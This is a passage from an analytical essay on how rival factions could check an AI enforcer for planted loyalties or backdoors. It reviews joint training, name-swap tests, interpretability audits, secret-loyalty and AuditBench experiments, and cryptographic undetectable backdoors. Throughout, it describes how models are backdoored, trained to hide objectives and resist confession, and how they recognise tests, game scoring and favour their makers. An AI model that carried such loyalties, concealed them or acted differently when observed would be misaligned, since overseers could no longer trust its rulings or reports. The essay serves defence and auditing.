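C would need to change OVIG before relying on it. The scheme depends on an honest majority in the committee and on the fear of losing a deposit, which protect C no better here than they did with rulings, so C should repeat training segments itself. OVIG also does not aim to catch deviations too small to show up in the gradients. Requiring every run to match bit for bit would catch them, though by the researchers' comparison it takes nearly five times as much extra computing. That looks worthwhile for a single model that a country will depend on.

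Like other proofs, these take their inputs as given, so if the declared dataset were poisoned, the proof would still be valid and the model would still contain the backdoor.

### From scratch or from an existing model

Training from scratch lets the factions control every stage, but they would need many chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for about 57 days. Renting that many would give the cloud company a chance to interfere. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, although the factions could sell them afterwards. The 80 chips in the factions' sealed pod would take four years to do the same training. V3 is a capable model, but the most expensive models cost far more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that some models then in training were costing closer to $1 billion.

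Adapting an existing open-weight model is much cheaper. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons step by step, for about $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours. The sealed pod could do that much work in 11 weeks. The factions would then, however, depend on DeepSeek, which has published V3's weights but not its training data. If DeepSeek had planted a backdoor, joint fine-tuning might not remove it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a planted backdoor only slowly.

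A middle course is to start from a model whose makers have published everything. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models, which let Choi and colleagues test their method on them. The Allen Institute for AI has released the data, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models, the larger of which have 32 billion weights. C could screen the data and repeat segments of the original training run.

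| Starting point | Cost of computing | What C can check about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| New model, trained jointly | About $5.6 million at V3's scale, or twice that with a full repeat | Every stage |
| Existing model with published data and checkpoints, fine-tuned jointly | About $0.3 million at R1's scale, plus any repeated segments | The fine-tuning, and as much of the original run as C pays to repeat |
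| Existing model with published weights only, fine-tuned jointly | About $0.3 million at R1's scale | The fine-tuning |

If the factions adopt an existing model, they should choose one released before their negotiations began. Its makers could not have known about the charter, so a backdoor that favours A would be very unlikely. A great power might still have planted a general-purpose trigger for later use. The factions could reduce that risk by listing five suitable models from different countries and drawing one by lot. A power that had corrupted one of the five would then have a one-in-five chance of its model being chosen.

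For three factions in a small country, fine-tuning a documented model together seems good enough. Two great powers would probably want to train a model from scratch, since each has the money to do so and reason to suspect everything the other's companies have published.

### A maker's influence over later versions

A company that trained the enforcer honestly could still influence it by training the next version. In 2026 two American courts reached opposite conclusions about how much a customer should worry about this. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the government declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the decision under two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

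Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, holding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that a deployed model doesn't change by itself, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the military and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin found no reason to expect this of Anthropic in particular, since many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update if they wished.

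On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At a hearing in May, Katsas and Neomi Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the company might together be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

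The legal dispute was partly about motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, the majority held that the law applies to "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that under the majority's reading, any supplier willing to enforce its contract terms would count as a risk.

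On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

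Rival factions could use both judges' reasoning, for different purposes. When they design the enforcer, they should follow Katsas and ask what a maker could do, because C cannot know what A's engineers intend. The poisoning experiments also suggest that testing a finished model, which was the Pentagon's main safeguard, could miss a backdoor. But suspicion alone is a poor ground for rejecting a new version, since any faction could cite it to block an urgent fix until it won concessions. Here Lin's demand for specific evidence is the better rule, and the charter could require an objecting faction to name the document, segment or test result it objects to.

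## Testing behaviour for hidden loyalties

Joint training blocks many ways of giving the enforcer a hidden preference, but not all, because a poisoned training example can look harmless. The factions can also test whether the finished model rules the same way whoever benefits. For example, if it lets B pay C a week late because of a bank strike, it must also let C pay B a week late for the same reason.

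Let x be a case, f(x) the enforcer's ruling, and s a swap of two factions' names wherever they appear. The enforcer is impartial if f(s(x)) = s(f(x)) for every case and every swap, meaning that swapping the names before the ruling gives the same result as swapping them after. One counterexample disproves impartiality, but testing cannot prove it because there are far more cases than anyone could run.

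The charter gives A 40 per cent of the revenue and B 30. A test that swaps the factions' names therefore has to swap them in the charter and the background facts too, so that B gets the 40 per cent and runs the oil terminals. Otherwise a fair enforcer would give different answers after the swap and fail the test.

A biased enforcer could also pass a test that only swaps the factions' names. One that always sided with whoever filed first would treat the names alike, but it would favour A if A's clerks usually filed early. The factions should therefore also vary details such as filing order. They should include cases with known answers too, because an enforcer that refused every request would also treat the factions equally. The enforcer could also be loyal to an outsider, such as a foreign government that buys the oil. Swapping A, B and C would never reveal that, so some cases should set one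 foreign buyer against another.

### A joint test with secret cases

If A's engineers knew the test cases, they could train the model to pass them. If C saw the final weights before writing its cases, it could search for the few on which the model stumbles and present them as typical. The factions can prevent both by committing to their cases before the weights exist:

1. The factions agree on the number of cases, the exchanges to try, and what result counts as a failure.
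2. Before the last stage of training, each faction writes 3,000 cases and the tribunal writes 1,000. The authors add a long random number to each case and publish the hash of the two together.
3. Training ends, and all three factions sign the hash of the final weights.
4. Each author carries the cases into a shared sealed facility, where computers built by each faction check the cases and the weights against their hashes.
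5. The model rules on every case four times, once as written and once for each of the three exchanges (A with B, A with C, B with C). Nothing leaves the facility until it finishes.
6. The authors reveal their cases and random numbers, and the facility releases the rulings.
7. Each faction repeats some of the rulings on its own computers.

Without the random number, A could guess a routine case, such as a request for B's usual monthly payment, and confirm the guess by hashing it. At the speed assumed for rechecking decisions, one copy of the model would need about 15 days for the 40,000 rulings, so ten copies could finish in a day and a half. If A won't share its weights, the last step also has to happen in the facility, on computers that the factions trust.

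C should ignore the cases that A wrote, because a faction that had planted a loyalty would avoid writing cases that would expose it. The factions should therefore count failures separately for each author. They also can't reuse a case once they have revealed it, since anyone could train the next version on it. Each author could write twice as many cases as the first test needs and keep half sealed for the next version. The published hashes would prove how old the sealed cases are.

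### Exchanging the names

Suppose swapping the names of factions A and B changes the ruling in 15 of the 10,000 cases, and in 12 of those the enforcer treated A more leniently than B on the same facts. Because the agreed software is deterministic, none of the 15 changes is random, so each shows that the names affected the ruling.

The names may favour A, or they may merely disturb rulings in either direction. A sign test assumes the second case and treats each change as a coin toss. Fifteen coins can fall in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways, and 1 + 15 + 105 + 455 = 576 of them have three heads or fewer. Another 576 have three tails or fewer, so the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 is 1,152 in 32,768, or about 0.035.

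An enforcer with no lean towards A or B would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 in about one test in 28. That justifies a second look but not an accusation. Because the factions try three exchanges, the risk of at least one false alarm at this level is about 10 per cent. They should therefore require a p-value below 0.05/3, or 0.017. A split of 12 to 3 doesn't meet that standard, but 13 to 2 does, at 0.007.

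The factions can settle the matter by testing the model on new cases. If 40,000 of them gave 60 changes and 48 favoured A, an unbiased model would produce a split that uneven only about three times in a million, and C could refuse the model without showing that anyone had planted the preference. The model might have absorbed it from public text that calls the commanders rebels, and C would lose money either way.

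The size of the lean also matters. Twelve changes in A's favour and three in B's make a net lean towards A of nine in 10,000. With 100 judgement calls a day, that is about 33 rulings a year if the test cases resemble live ones. If no ruling had changed, the factions could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in 10,000 similar cases, or about 11 a year, would change.

A more sensitive test would compare the probabilities the model gives to "pay" and "refuse" before it picks one. If "pay" gets 71 per cent on average when A is the claimant and 68 per cent when B is, this lean towards A might rarely change a ruling, but 10,000 pairs of probabilities would reveal it far more clearly than 15 changed rulings. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests a related check of whether a model gives real weight to actions that would help a suspected beneficiary, even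 when it chooses something else.

The factions could also check whether the model's written reasoning reveals a preference. *Value Leakage* (2026) compares a model's answers in two matched conditions, only one of which makes the answer matter to the model's own values. In its Donation Bet task, for example, an estimate on one side of a threshold leads to the outcome the model would be expected to prefer. The researchers treat each run as either biased or unbiased and infer the share of biased runs from the difference between the conditions.

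Suppose that in close disputes before an enforcer, a claimant wins 50 per cent of the time under a neutral label and 56 per cent of the time when the label is A. If a biased run always favours A, the biased share p satisfies 0.56 = p + (1 − p) × 0.50, so p is 12 per cent. Suppose also that in 95 per cent of runs the enforcer's reasoning contains a denial of bias. Nobody can tell which individual runs were biased, but only 5 per cent of runs lack a denial, so at least 7 per cent of all runs must be biased and also contain one. That is more than half of the biased runs, so C would know not to rely on the enforcer's explanations.

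### A trigger that testing will not find

All these tests assume that a loyalty would be visible in ordinary cases, but a backdoor might activate only when a case contains a particular string of eight word fragments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are 50,000⁸, or about 4 × 10³⁷, possible strings. A computer that had tried a trillion every second since the beginning of the universe would have had about one chance in 90 million of finding the right one. If the trigger had to be a natural phrase, with perhaps 20 plausible choices for each fragment, there would be only about 26 billion possibilities, but an attacker has no reason to use a natural phrase.

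The factions can make a trigger of this kind harder to use. They could accept requests only in a fixed format and have another faction's model reword any attached document before the enforcer reads it, which would usually break up an exact string. They would also have to round payments, since the digits of an unrounded sum could serve as a code. These measures would not stop a trigger that consists of a situation, such as an emergency declared while C's commander is abroad.

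A newer method may avoid the search. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that finetuning a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers can expose hidden behaviour. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, and the training examples don't need to resemble the hidden behaviour closely. C could do this to a copy of the enforcer and then discard it. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has properly compared it with other ways of auditing a model.

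### An experiment with planted loyalties

To find out how well audits work, researchers build model organisms, which are models with a known flaw. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights), an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to be loyal to a particular politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage if a user held extreme views and wanted to do something drastic that would help this politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

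The training set had 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged the extremist. In the rest it refused, either because the user was merely frustrated or because the beneficiary was a different politician. An extra penalty during training kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's. In new conversations written by a different AI model, all three sizes of the model showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the cases where they were meant to. They also showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user wasn't extreme and at most 1 per cent of those about another politician.

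The examples of refusal made the loyalty specific to the chosen politician. A version trained without them also encouraged extremists who supported other politicians in 19 per cent of conversations, mostly politicians who resembled the chosen one. An attacker who carelessly left out such examples would therefore leave more evidence for a tester to find.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as a black box, meaning that the auditors saw only inputs and outputs. They used five sets of fixed prompts:

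- asking the model directly whom it served
- writing the opening words of a confession for it to continue
- doing the same in what looked like a private notepad
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continued a text
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

They also used Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model questions another at length. For each method they varied how much the auditor knew.

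| What the auditor knew | Fixed prompts: attempts that exposed the loyalty (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0%, 0%, 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0%, 0%, 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| Also the situation that activates the loyalty | 0%, 0%, 0% | Loyalty never appeared |
| Also the politician, but not the situation | 4.7%, 3.3%, 6.0% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
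| Both the situation and the politician | 4.7%, 13.3%, 16.7% | Loyalty appeared in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations |

An auditor who knew only the politician did best by asking the 7-billion-weight model directly, which worked in 5 of 30 attempts. Even the last row is less encouraging than it looks, because a model without loyalty training may also help an extremist who asks persistently. Before that training, the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its Petri conversations.

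Rival factions have an advantage over most auditors because they know whom to suspect. C can ask about A and B by name, which puts it in the fourth row. At a 5 per cent success rate per attempt, a hundred attempts would almost certainly produce a true confession. But models also invent confessions when pressed. Across the experiment, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, and only 71 did. Lamerton and Roger could discard the other 35 because they knew what they had planted, but C would not know which confessions to discard.

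C could get around this by comparing beneficiaries, which is the same idea as exchanging the factions' names. When Lamerton and Roger gave the auditor the right situation and changed only the politician's name, fixed prompts exposed a loyalty in 18 per cent of attempts for the real beneficiary and 4 to 8 per cent for four others. The method depends on testing the right situation. With 10 possible beneficiaries, 200 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, C would need 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive for even a moderately broad list. Three factions with a country's revenue at stake could pay for that search, but they might still leave out the situation that mattered.

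Screening the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of the total, and the loyalty still appeared in 55 to 65 per cent of the conversations where it was meant to. An AI model then rated 100 random conversations from each mixture. Of those it rated most worrying, five of seven, three of five and one of three, respectively, were poisoned. A person who checked those few would have found the attack each time.

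That result depended heavily on the subject, because advice on political violence stands out in a training set, whereas a thousand rulings each slightly too generous to A would not. Instilling a loyalty does seem to take more data than instilling a simple trigger, which helps the defenders. In the same set-up, a model learned to respond to a fixed phrase about a sunset with perfect reliability after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000.

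These models were small by the standards of 2026, and the loyalty was crude. A better-funded attacker could probably make one that appeared more reliably when the attacker wanted it. But the audits were also small, with 30 attempts for each set of prompts, and the researchers did not look inside the models, which they expect would give better results.

### How broad a loyalty can be

The planted loyalty applied in one kind of situation and led to one kind of act. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies loyalties by how widely the situations and acts vary. The trigger can range from a secret password to any chance to help the beneficiary, which the model looks for in every case. The act can range from one fixed response to whatever the model judges most useful. An enforcer loyal to A could have any combination of trigger and act within these ranges.

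| What activates it | What it does | Example | What a test could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code | One fixed act | A code in an invoice makes the enforcer approve that invoice | Nothing, unless a test contains the code |
| A code | Whatever helps A | A code in a decree makes it settle every doubt in that case in A's favour | Nothing, unless a test contains the code |
| Its own judgement | One fixed act | It renews A's emergencies when C seems unable to object | A lean in emergency cases |
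| Its own judgement | Whatever helps A | It leans towards A in any close case that matters enough | A lean in many cases, if it doesn't recognise the test |

The agenda accompanies a position paper presented at ICML, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026). The paper argues that the threat is neglected but that defenders have a starting point, because a secretly loyal model serves a particular person, company or state, whereas a model that goes wrong by accident could pursue almost any goal. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* adds that nobody can list every possible trigger, but the number of actors with the means and motive to corrupt a model is limited, so a tester can write a set of cases for each. A single input can test a suspected trigger but not a suspected loyalty, so each actor takes more work to investigate.

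Kwon and colleagues also cite Grok 4, a deployed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was found in July 2025 to look up Musk's stated opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to the agenda, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, an enforcer might favour A because it knows that A's engineers trained it. Testers should therefore also vary what the model reads about its own origin.

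How much this argument helps rival factions depends on whether a loyalty shows up when the tester has the right name but not the right situation. The narrow loyalty in the Qwen models mostly did not. A broad loyalty should be easier to find because it would affect more cases, but the agenda lists whether anyone can build one with current methods as an open question.

The agenda recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the models they evaluate. Each faction should therefore write its own test cases and grade the results with its own software. If all three used an AI model from the enforcer's maker to generate the tests, a hidden loyalty in that model could lead it to omit the cases that would expose the enforcer's loyalty.

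### Models that recognise tests

A broadly loyal model could still pass if it could tell a test from a real case, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low deception rates it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The latest measurements come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity to review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Among earlier models, the figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent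 for Opus 5. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction.

Other figures count how often a model mentions that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does this significantly more often than earlier models. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found the opposite trend in OpenAI's models: GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of samples, against 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. A lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model noticed fewer tests, because recent models have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals.

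OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, from oversight gaming, in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The card acknowledges that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings, and lists evaluation awareness among the reasons.

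*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In a task that offered a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. Adding a line at the start of the instructions, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced the rate to 7 per cent. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The post calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days and this comparison covers a single task. Fable 5.2 also behaved almost perfectly on most of the other tasks designed to tempt it, but exploited a flaw in the scoring of an ordinary programming task.

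A tester who had seen only the 7 per cent would have underestimated the problem by a factor of five, and for an enforcer the error could be much larger. If the name exchange changed no rulings in 10,000 cases, the factions would conclude that the enforcer favours one side in fewer than three of every 10,000 similar cases. But if the enforcer recognises 99 per cent of the tests and rules fairly in those, only 100 of the cases were informative. It could then favour A in up to 3 per cent of real cases, or three a day. The same correction applies to every other behavioural result, and no one knows how often a model recognises tests when it is trying to hide that it does.

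The factions have an advantage over companies that test chatbots because the enforcer's software is deterministic, so a real case and an exact copy of it always get the same ruling. The model can recognise a test only from its text, so the factions can build tests out of real requests. Before the charter takes effect, they could let the enforcer rule on live requests for six months while human officials make the binding decisions. That would produce about 18,000 real judgement calls, and the factions could swap the names in each.

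This comparison can also expose a model that behaves fairly only when it recognises a test. If the enforcer favoured A in the real case but recognised the altered copy as a test and judged it fairly, the two rulings would differ and the factions would see it. A very capable model might avoid detection by noticing that the "B" in the copy runs A's oil terminals and treating it as A. To make this less likely, testers should prefer requests that contain few such clues.

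The factions can also measure how convincing their invented cases are by mixing 1,000 of them with 1,000 real ones and asking the enforcer and several unrelated models to tell them apart. A model that guessed would get about 1,000 right, and a score above 1,044 would suggest that something gives the invented cases away. The unrelated models are needed because an enforcer with a hidden loyalty might pretend not to know.

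These methods don't work for a coup or an invasion, because the factions have no genuine records of the enforcer handling one. They would have to invent the cases, and a model could reasonably suspect that any such request is a test. A hidden loyalty would help A most in these cases, which is another reason to leave them to the tribunal.

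## Inspecting the model's internals

A faction that holds the weights can examine the calculations behind the enforcer's answers. In principle, this could expose a loyalty that no test triggered, such as one that stays dormant until a coup.

C needs to know that no request anyone could file would lead the enforcer to favour one side. In the notation of the name exchange, f(s(x)) = s(f(x)) must hold for every x. But current tools mostly provide evidence that something exists. An inspector might find a pattern of activity that appears when A files a claim and pushes the ruling towards "pay", which would be a good reason to reject the model. If the inspector finds no such pattern, C learns little unless it knows how often he finds such patterns when they exist.

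### Tools for reading a model's activity

When a model processes a text, each of its layers represents each fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts a yes-or-no fact. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and requests that benefit faction A gave (3, 1) and (4, 2) while requests that benefit faction B gave (1, 3) and (2, 4). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 2 for A and −2 for B, so the sign identifies the beneficiary. For a real model, a computer finds the weights from many labelled examples.

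That probe would also work on an honest enforcer, which has to identify who is asking in order to apply the charter. C needs a probe that detects when the model biases a ruling in A's favour, and building one requires examples of such rulings. C could train a copy of the enforcer to favour A and build the probe from the copy, but a loyalty planted by another method might look different inside the model. In 2024 Anthropic researchers used simple probes to detect, almost perfectly, when models with a planted backdoor were about to misbehave. They cautioned that their method of planting the backdoor might have made it unusually easy to detect. Probes take little compute to run, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model and an investigating agent.

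A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds patterns in a model's activations without anyone labelling them in advance. It is trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary, using as few patterns as possible. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), which is strongest in texts about oil, (0, 1), which is strongest in texts about the army, and (0.7, 0.7), which is strongest in texts about C's commander. The activations (2.1, 2.1) could be 2.1 units each of oil and army, or 3 units of C's commander. The autoencoder uses the commander pattern because it needs only that one. The patterns are called features, and a person or another model names each one after reading the texts where it is strongest. The name is a guess, and the dictionary may lack the feature that matters.

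An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in words. An inspector could ask it whom the enforcer is trying to help. The answers are easy to read, but the oracle can make them up.

Whichever tool suggests a pattern, the inspector can test it by strengthening or removing the pattern and checking whether the ruling changes.

### The auditing game

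In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind trial of such tools. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from the program that graded the model during training, including by exploiting that program's supposed mistakes. The model had learned about the mistakes from invented documents, which described graders that gave higher scores for chocolate in recipes, film recommendations and needless decimal points. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not.

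The teams knew there was something to find, and they could search the training data to confirm a suspicion. Three factions that train their enforcer together would also have that data, but an inspector who receives only the finished weights would not.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They left five of the supposed mistakes out of the later training, and the model exploited those as well, which suggests that it had acquired the general objective. After they trained it to resist questioning, confessions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret. In the original game, having the model write the user's next message had revealed something relevant in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant"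 had done so in 11.4 per cent, but neither method worked on the replica.

An autoencoder did better, even though it was trained on the original Llama model rather than the replica. One of its features was active wherever the replica exploited a grader's mistake, and also in the invented documents about those mistakes. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers did not run a new game, so nobody knows whether an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have recognised what the feature meant.

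### AuditBench

Testing inspectors on a single planted objective can't show how often they succeed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned their behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations that showed it, mixed with as many ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, either with examples of good evasive answers alone or with penalties for confessing as well. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

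The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 fragments and then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Looks inside the model | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
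| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the target to write users' messages | No | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the openings of the target's replies | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated questioner | No | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the target honest | Yes | 22.3% |

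The investigator did best with tools that did not use the model's internals. The five internal tools helped with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the milder silencing. On those, they averaged 46.9 per cent success, against 40.2 per cent for chat alone. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the milder silencing, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on models whose training had penalised confessions.

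The investigator caused part of the trouble by using its tools badly. Changes meant to make models honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent effort following up on those false admissions. In a model that cheated on programming tests, an autoencoder pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might do better.

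The tools sometimes made a large difference. One model disparaged proposed laws on AI. Chat alone exposed this in 1 run of 16, the autoencoder in 8, and the activation oracle in 14, though two of the helper-model tools exposed it in 15. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped with it, but when the helper got it to write users' messages, it invented users who worked for Anthropic. This model most resembles an enforcer that treats A's requests differently, so C should have the enforcer write imaginary requests and check who files them.

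The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, but in 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and received penalties for confessing. On these harder models, which are the kind an attacker would choose, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two points. Suppose C thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the enforcer is loyal to A. If an audit never raises a false alarm and would find such a loyalty 22 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers C's estimate only to 8 per cent. With a detection rate of 87 per cent, which the best tool achieved on the easiest models, a clean result would lower it to 1.5 per cent.

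Some audits have gone better. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person and an auditing agent together caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. Those saboteurs were not trained to conceal themselves, but anyone planting a loyalty in an enforcer would surely add such training. Results on the AuditBench models may also overstate what inspectors can do, since brief training on one behaviour tends to leave an unusually clear trace.

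### Backdoors that inspectors cannot find

Better tools should raise these rates, but cryptography limits what any tool can do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse".

An attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an inspector who can only submit inputs and see the answers. The attacker adds a component that checks part of each input for a valid digital signature and flips the answer if it finds one. Suppose A did this to the enforcer and hid signatures in the reference codes of its invoices. To find a single input that triggers the backdoor, C would have to forge A's signature, and seeing a hundred of A's doctored invoices wouldn't help. This holds as long as the signature scheme is secure and the inspector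 has realistic computing power. An inspector who can open the model could still notice the signature checker.

The other result covers an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple kinds of network, each with one layer of random weights. In one kind, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and takes the cosine of the result. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random weights. He picks them so that adding one secret pattern to any input shifts every neuron's sum by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and flips the answer. To distinguish these weights from ordinary random ones, an inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, related to the lattice problems behind some post-quantum signatures.

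Language models are far more complicated than these networks, so neither proof shows that A could hide a backdoor in the enforcer from an inspector who has the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the second kind of result to any neural network whose maker scrambles it before release with indistinguishability obfuscation, which keeps a program's behaviour but hides how it works. The version for language models also needs a way to hide a message in ordinary-looking text. The construction is purely theoretical, and the factions could refuse a scrambled model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that covers ordinary deep image classifiers under a standard hardness assumption, which brings the threat closer to practice.

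Whether a backdoor can have this kind of protection also depends on how it got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples cannot get it. If training on the attacker's examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, anyone with as many similar examples can train a recogniser the same way. A trigger that is infeasible to learn, such as a valid signature, can't enter the model through poisoned labels. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

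This result strengthens the case for joint training. A shared seed stops a cheat from manipulating the random numbers, and repeating segments of the run makes secret edits to the weights risky, so a cheat has to rely mostly on poisoned data. Kaneko's proof does not cover poisoned texts designed around a secret. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, and C would have none until A used it. After that, C could learn to recognise the trigger and search the record of past rulings for earlier uses.

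C could also try to catch the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game. An attacker alters a model so that it misbehaves on one input and almost nowhere else, and a defender has to judge whether a given input is the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power wins if the alteration affects a small enough share of inputs relative to the model's complexity. A defender with realistic computing power can still defend any class of models that is easy to learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defence works for every program of moderate size. The game also assumes that the trigger is random, whereas A would choose its own, which the paper notes would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to plant.

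### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, and compares them to washing, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose a program should add numbers and keep the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find 47 + 85, a user draws a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 47 + 60, which gives 7, then for 85 − 60, which gives 25, and finally for 7 + 25, which gives 32, the right answer. The user never asked for 47 + 85 itself, so an attacker who had corrupted only that question would gain nothing. Any of the three calls might hit an error, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

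The proofs cover tasks whose right answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a member of a class that includes shallow decision trees. The revenue clause is linear, but ordinary code already handles it. Nobody knows how to break the question of whether a strike is an emergency into random questions unrelated to the strike.

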